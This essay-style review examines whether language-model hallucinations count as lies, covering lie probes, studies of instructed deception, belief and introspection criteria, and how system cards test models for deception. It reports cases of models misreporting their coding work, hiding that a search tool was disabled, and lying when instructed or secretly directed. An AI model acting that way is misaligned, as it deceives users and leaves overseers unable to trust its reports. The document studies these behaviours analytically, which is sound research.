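Very few researchers have compared lies and hallucinations directly. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* describes a lie probe for Mistral 7B that reacted both to requested lies and to answers the model made up for unanswerable questions. This is only weak evidence that hallucinations look like lies, because the probe also reacted when the model wrote fiction and when it correctly answered reasoning and coding questions. According to the paper, the probe may detect that the model is doing something other than retrieving facts. Such a probe would react to a hallucination because the model had no fact to retrieve, as we would expect from Cheang and colleagues' results on recall.

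*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that a lie detector worked much better on deceptive responses when the model had been instructed to deceive. For Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. For uninstructed deception, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The uninstructed responses aren't necessarily hallucinations, but like hallucinations they were produced without an instruction to deceive.

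Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in response to simple factual questions that it rarely got wrong, and searched for the attention heads that mattered most to the lying. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its wrong answers to about its normal hallucination rate. The instructed lies therefore depended on a small set of heads that were apparently not needed for the model's ordinary errors.

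However, the 12 heads may mainly pass on the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues also found that the lies depended on attention, around layers 11 and 12, to words such as "lie" in the prompt. Ordinary hallucinations involve no such instruction, so they wouldn't depend on those heads even if the model internally represented its answer as false.

The most direct comparison comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, who measured honest answers, instructed lies and hallucinations in the same small models. The measure, residual rank, is higher when the hidden states of a text vary in many directions:

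residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

The singular values measure how much the hidden states at one layer extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the eight largest account for 80% of the total, the residual rank is 0.2. Nyoma averaged the residual rank over all layers and expected lies to score higher, because the model would represent both the truth and the falsehood.

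| Model | Honest answers | Hallucinations | Instructed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

On residual rank, hallucinations fell between honest answers and lies, slightly closer to honest answers. In Phi-3-mini, the three groups did not overlap. Hallucinations also scored above honest answers in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, though Nyoma acknowledges that residual rank partly reflects uncertainty in that model. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a hallucinating model is more likely to be unsure of its answer than to be hiding the truth.

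The evidence is weak, though. The lies came from only 40 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 for Phi-3-mini, and the hallucinations came from different questions. The prompts for the lies were also longer, because they set up a role-playing game, and longer texts tend to have a higher residual rank (a text of eight tokens or fewer always scores zero). To check the effect of length, Nyoma padded the honest prompts for the smallest model, which raised their score from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. But the padding was one word repeated many times, which adds little variety, and Nyoma reports no such check for hallucinations.

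No study appears to have convincingly compared hallucinations with deliberate lies inside a large model. Such a comparison would need questions that the model reliably answers correctly and questions that it can't answer, each asked once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one of the same length. Researchers could then see whether a probe's score rises when the model is told to deceive, when it lacks the knowledge, or only when it contradicts something it knows. None of these studies measured the errors that models make under ordinary prompts despite knowing the answer. Those errors should form a separate group, because they are the hallucinations most likely to resemble lies.

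## Whether saying what one represents as false is dishonest

Finding that a hallucinating model represents its own answer as false would not be enough to show that the answer is dishonest. Researchers would also have to show that this representation amounts to a belief, that the model was asserting the answer rather than, for instance, continuing a story, and that the belief could have influenced what the model wrote. Some accounts of lying also require an intent to mislead. People usually meet all these conditions together, so we rarely check them separately, but a language model can meet some of them without meeting the others.

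### When a representation counts as a belief

Researchers can find out what people believe without taking their word for it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two ways. One is to let a person choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. The other is to pay for forecasts by a rule that earns people the most, on average, if they state their real confidence. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in its hidden states.

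They set four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The last column is a rough assessment of probes trained with labels.

| Criterion | What it requires | How well truth probes do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Very well on simple facts, worse when the model has to count or combine steps |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and survive rephrasing | Well on "not" in the middle layers, poorly on unusual wording |
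| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Partly |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to output | Well when it labels statements, poorly when it answers questions |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs too, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. But on settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

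They also suggest testing claims on which a model can't have a reasonable opinion, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. For such claims, a good measure of belief should presumably be close to one half. The unsupervised methods that Canavan and colleagues tested failed a similar test with political value judgements.

Coherence requires, for example, that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading. Otherwise it would be hard to say what the model believes. Contrast-consistent search showed that coherence alone is too weak a criterion, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

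Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model would fail their requirement if it stored truth along one direction but reversed the sign for some subjects. However, a more varied representation could qualify if researchers had a theory for predicting where to look for each kind of sentence. Poulis and colleagues' findings about the depth at which models resolve "not" are a small step towards such a theory.

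Whether a model uses a representation probably matters most to a charge of dishonesty. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then picks the newspaper, it was using that representation. But a belief's effect on behaviour depends on the model's aim. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs, yet they give opposite answers, so a model can be using a belief even when it asserts the opposite.

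The evidence that models use their internal truth signal is mixed. Marks and Tegmark made a model accept false statements by shifting its hidden states, but Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction did not improve answers to factual questions. The signal is therefore more like a belief when a model judges a statement someone else wrote than when it answers from memory, which is when most of the hallucinations discussed here occur.

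The model must also hold the relevant belief when it makes the false statement. Researchers conclude that a model erred despite knowing the answer when it answers correctly in one conversation and wrongly in another. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that standard models carry no memory between conversations, and that a prompt may temporarily change what a model believes. A right answer under one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model believed it while giving a different answer under another. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs have to be.

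### Whether the model is asserting anything

An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, because he isn't asserting it. To assert something is to present it as true to someone who may rely on it, and a model doesn't do this with every sentence it writes.

Base models mostly fail this condition. When a base model gives a high probability to "yes" after "Is Sting a police officer?", it predicts how a document is likely to continue. Liu and colleagues tested two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. OPT-6.7b, one of the models Azaria and Mitchell used in a paper with "lying" in its title, is also a base model. Some of the earliest evidence of "lying" therefore came from models that arguably asserted nothing.

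Developers train assistants to answer questions, and users rely on the answers. One can doubt that an assistant is a speaker in the full sense and still accept that its unqualified reply to a factual question works as an assertion. Role-play and fiction are exceptions. If a model answers wrongly after a story about a weak student, it may be continuing the story. This exception hardly affects the results of Simhi and colleagues, who got nearly as many errors with realistic requests.

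### Whether the model can report what a probe reads

A witness who has forgotten a face may still react to it in a way that a brain scanner detects. If the witness then says "I have never seen this man", the statement is false but not a lie. Similarly, reading information from a model's hidden states with a probe doesn't show that the model could have put that information into words.

Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean the special way in which people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which you know about directly but other people have to infer from your face or what you say. According to the paper, privileged access matters for language models because it separates reports that depend on internal states from reports based on evidence that anyone could use.

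The main test for this in language models is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. Researchers add the vector for a known concept to a model's hidden states and check whether the model can detect the addition and name the concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey found that models could sometimes do both. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

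Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on honesty. Researchers can write the start of a model's reply, so that the model appears to have given an answer it never chose. Some models could use their earlier intentions to distinguish this planted text from their own. A speaker who can tell whether it meant to say something has some of the access to its own intentions that lying requires.

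*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a result that looks much like the gap between probes and answers. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which denied that anything had happened. But the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

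The information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the concepts were equally common. So even with help, the model missed most injections and often couldn't identify the concept. But the experiment shows that a signal can be present in the hidden states, absent from the answer, and partly available once the prompt changes. An explanation was enough to improve the answers, without any added reason to stop hiding something, so the original denial looks more like a failure to use the signal than a decision to conceal it.

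Other researchers doubt that these experiments show introspection at all. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a convincing test:

- The model must need privileged access, so cues in the input must not be enough to solve the task.
- The model must represent its own representations, and not just perform the task well.

They then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states but couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may only have noticed that something was unusual.

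Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a similar standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under it, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A model can infer its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it has just written. This doesn't meet the standard, because a different model given the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as accurately.

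By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. However, predicting one's own behaviour is not the same as noticing that one's answer is false. In *LLM Introspection*, a review from December 2026, Shiller repeats many of the injection experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, but that outsiders can't examine the most promising models directly.

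Honesty probably requires less than these standards demand. A witness who has learned from past mistakes that they are bad at recognising faces misleads the court if they identify a suspect with complete certainty, even though anyone who knew their record could also have concluded that they were unreliable. Similarly, if a model can predict from an obscure name that its answer is probably wrong, it has a reason to express doubt, even if another model could predict this from the question. Singh and colleagues' objections therefore count more against claims of introspection than against the idea that a model could be honest about its uncertainty.

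Honesty depends on whether the information can affect what the model writes, and information about uncertainty often can. GPT-5-mini declined many of the questions it would have got wrong, and *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that recent leading models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and base decisions on it. How well they do this depends on the kind of question and on whether it is multiple-choice or short-answer. The smaller models that Yax and colleagues tested were much worse at this before training.

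The evidence that a model can access a hidden right answer is much weaker. In 1,000 attempts, the model never produced some of the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first, so it would be strange to say that the model was concealing them.

A mismatch between what a model represents and what it says may be dangerous even if the model can't report it. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, models that act deceptively often seem unaware of it, and Lindsey worries that one part of a model could do something harmful without the rest registering it. Developers would want to detect such cases whether or not they count as lies.

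### Mismatch and intent

Simhi and colleagues call a hallucination "dishonest" when the model's answer does not match its internal knowledge. They take the idea from Evans and colleagues, who define a dishonest answer as one that differs from what the system believes. By this definition, every error a model makes despite knowing the correct answer is dishonest, whatever caused it.

That seems too broad. Simhi and colleagues suggest that when a model has the knowledge but answers wrongly and with low certainty, it may have failed to retrieve the fact. A person who blanks on a colleague's name and uses the wrong one also contradicts what they know, but they aren't being dishonest. Evans and colleagues' definition avoids this problem only if "believes" refers to what the speaker has in mind at the time, rather than to anything the speaker has stored.

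Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which even a confident contradiction between probe and answer doesn't meet. They note that deception in humans involves modeling what other people think, and they saw no such ability in the language models they studied. This probably doesn't hold for current assistants, which are far better at working out what a user believes. But having the ability doesn't show that a model uses it when it hallucinates.

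Researchers could test for intent by checking whether a model's falsehoods depend on their likely effect on the listener. A liar has little reason to lie to someone who already knows the truth, or when nothing is at stake. If a model's false answers became rarer under those conditions, intent would be a reasonable explanation. So far, the errors that models make despite knowing the answer don't seem to follow this pattern, since a story that excused poor answers made such errors only slightly more common.

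In place of intent, Evans and colleagues look for strong selection with little pressure towards truth. Ordinary benchmark grading doesn't fit that description well, because a guess earns a point only if it is right. But if human raters prefer answers that sound confident and can't check them, training may select for a confident tone whether or not the confidence is warranted.

### Indifference to truth

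A third possibility is that models neither tell the truth nor lie, because truth plays no part in how they produce text. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that a system built to produce convincing text has no concern for truth, so its true and false statements come from the same indifferent process. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves misleading the audience about the speaker's aims. They think that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

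This view has advantages because it doesn't require a model to believe otherwise or intend to mislead, and it describes an invented birthday better than the word "lie" does.

This argument's weak point is that it infers how a system works from what it was built for. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the same inference in a closely related argument, that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict text. They reply that humans are partly the product of evolution, which favours reproduction, but we track the truth in some areas because doing so is useful. Tracking the truth may also be useful for predicting text, as Azaria and Mitchell argued.

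A defender of the bullshit account could accept all of this, because a speaker can detect the truth without caring about it. A salesman may know exactly which of his claims are false and still choose among them only by what sells. Refuting the account therefore requires evidence about what determines the output, not just evidence that hidden states separate true from false. When GPT-5-mini was free to decline, for instance, it dropped mainly the answers that were likely to be wrong, which an entirely indifferent speaker wouldn't do. But an instruction to guess was enough to make it answer anyway, so neither complete indifference to truth nor firm commitment to it seems to describe the model well.

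Indifference may also be measurable. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose an index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives each claim and whether it asserts the claim (1) or denies it (0). Suppose a model gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. A consistent liar would deny the first two and assert the others, so r would be −0.99 and the index would still be 0.01. A speaker who asserts the first and last claims and denies the middle two has an r of 0 and an index of 1. The index therefore doesn't distinguish honest speakers from consistent liars, but it does distinguish both from speakers whose claims are unrelated to their beliefs.

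Liang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more indifferent to truth by this measure, which fits the older finding that post-training damages calibration. But the measure needs an estimate of the model's beliefs, so it still depends on the first condition for dishonesty. If the estimate comes from output probabilities, a high index shows a conflict between two kinds of output, which may depend on how researchers ask the question.

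### Guessing without saying so

The evidence that models can act on their uncertainty raises the question of whether it is dishonest for a model to state a guess as a fact when it has no better answer.

By Friedl and colleagues' definition, saying what one represents as false isn't dishonest if it is one's best guess. This definition works well enough for a yes-or-no question but gives an odd result for a birthday. A model that knows nothing about a person and answers "3 July" gives that date a probability of about 1 in 365, so by its own estimate the statement is almost certainly false. If the model had beliefs in the full sense, the statement would come close to a lie, even though no other single date would be a better guess.

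The oddity disappears if we consider what the answer conveys. In a quiz, everybody understands that contestants may guess, so "3 July" means roughly "that is my best attempt". When a user needs the date for a form, the same answer conveys that the speaker knows it. Models learn to answer partly on tests that work like quizzes and then reply to users in the same way, so they mislead users with guesses that would be innocent in a quiz.

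A confident guess is a failure of honesty if the model could have acted on its uncertainty and the user had no reason to expect a guess. It isn't a lie, because the model isn't trying to steer the user away from something it represents as true. If a model learned a false claim from its training text and gives it nearly all the probability, its confident answer is an honest mistake, because it has no uncertainty to report. If a small model has no usable signal of uncertainty, the company that sells it as a reliable source of answers deserves the criticism.

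### A problem of capability or of alignment

What developers should do depends on which description is right. If hallucination is a lack of capability, then more knowledge, better reasoning and access to web search should prevent most of it. If it is a problem of alignment, meaning that the model doesn't do what its developers and users want even though it could, some hallucination will remain after those improvements, and only a change in training can remove it.

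OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, treats hallucination and deception separately. It covers hallucination in section 7, "Hallucinations", and deception in section 8.3, "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users", which is part of section 8, "Alignment". For the hallucination test, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and measured how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Neither measure shows whether the model had a better answer or any sign that it might be wrong.

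The deception tests instead concern what a model reports about its own work. "Coding Deception" counts false reports, such as a claim to have checked something the model didn't check. "Broken Search Tool" gives the model a task that normally requires a search, disables the search tool, and counts the final messages that don't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often. OpenAI chose tasks likely to bring out such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

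OpenAI gives two reasons for paying special attention to deception. A model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and such behaviour may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations. A further difference, which OpenAI does not mention, is that the text in front of a model usually records what it did and which tools it had. The model therefore has access to the truth in the most straightforward sense, whereas it has to recall a fact such as someone's birthday from memory. OpenAI's division roughly follows the access condition, whether or not the company intended it to.

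OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the same arrangement. It lists "Hallucinations" before "Alignment" and adds a test called "Blocker Deception", a heading that also appears in OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic has grouped these subjects differently. According to *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026), the card's "Alignment Assessment" has case studies of both honesty and hallucinations. Another part of the summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, states that the card treats honesty as a cluster of properties, including asserting only what one believes to be true, expressing appropriate uncertainty instead of guessing when confidence is low, and not creating false impressions. By that standard, a confident guess about a birthday is a failure of honesty and belongs under alignment.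 Anthropic has since published cards for newer models, which may group the subjects differently.

The heading under which a company lists hallucination is weak evidence of what it thinks causes the problem. OpenAI lists hallucination outside alignment, yet its own researchers blame much of it on grading that rewards guesses, which sounds like a problem of training a model toward the wrong goal. The practical question is which remedies work, and the results so far give some support both to treating hallucination as a lack of knowledge and to treating it as an alignment problem. Larger models have learned more facts and so have fewer occasions to guess. But Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers than its predecessor and also made more errors, so greater knowledge alone is not enough.

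Search has the same limitation. It can supply a birthday that somebody has published, and may remove a large share of everyday hallucinations. But when the search fails or finds nothing, the model must either admit that it doesn't know or invent an answer. OpenAI's broken search test measures which it does. It seems reasonable to treat the missing knowledge as a capability problem and the undisclosed guess as an alignment problem, even though both contribute to the same false sentence.

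### An unknown birthday, a slip and an instructed lie

The conditions give different results for three typical falsehoods.

| Condition | Unknown birthday | Error despite knowledge | Instructed lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief that conflicts with the answer | Only that the date is probably wrong | The model has stored the fact, but may not be representing it at the time | Yes, if the model answers correctly without the instruction |
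| An assertion | Yes, unless the setting invites guesses | Yes, unless it is part of a role | Depends on who gave the instruction |
| Access to the conflict | Often, in models that can abstain selectively | Uncertain | Yes |
| Intent to mislead | No evidence | No evidence | Depends on who gave the instruction |

Stating the birthday is not a lie, but it can still be dishonest in the weaker sense of hiding doubt. The model can avoid this dishonesty by saying that it doesn't know the date, without having to learn it.

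Errors that a model makes despite knowing the right answer are the hardest to classify, because the studies that establish the knowledge rarely measure what the model represented when it made the error. Prasad and colleagues' model could correct or retract many of its false claims once a probe had flagged them, which gives some idea of how accessible its knowledge was. A person who corrects a mistake as soon as someone asks "are you sure?" has usually been careless rather than deceitful. The verdict would change from carelessness to deceit if a model reliably represented the right answer while writing the wrong one, and stopped giving the wrong answer when it had nothing to gain from it.

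When a model is told to lie, its behaviour alone can show that it uses the truth. A model without the relevant knowledge would label about half of a set of true and false statements correctly. Llama 3.1 8B got 90% wrong under Long and colleagues' deceptive prompt, which it could hardly have done without using the right answer to pick the wrong one. Ordinary hallucinations don't provide comparable evidence.

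An instructed lie may deceive nobody. If a user asks for a false answer and gets one, the exchange is closer to a game. But if a company secretly instructs the model to mislead the user, the user takes the answer as an assertion and is deceived. The intent to deceive may then be the company's, but the model still represents the truth and uses it to produce the falsehood. The censored answers that Casademunt and colleagues studied are similar, except that training seems to have replaced the instruction.
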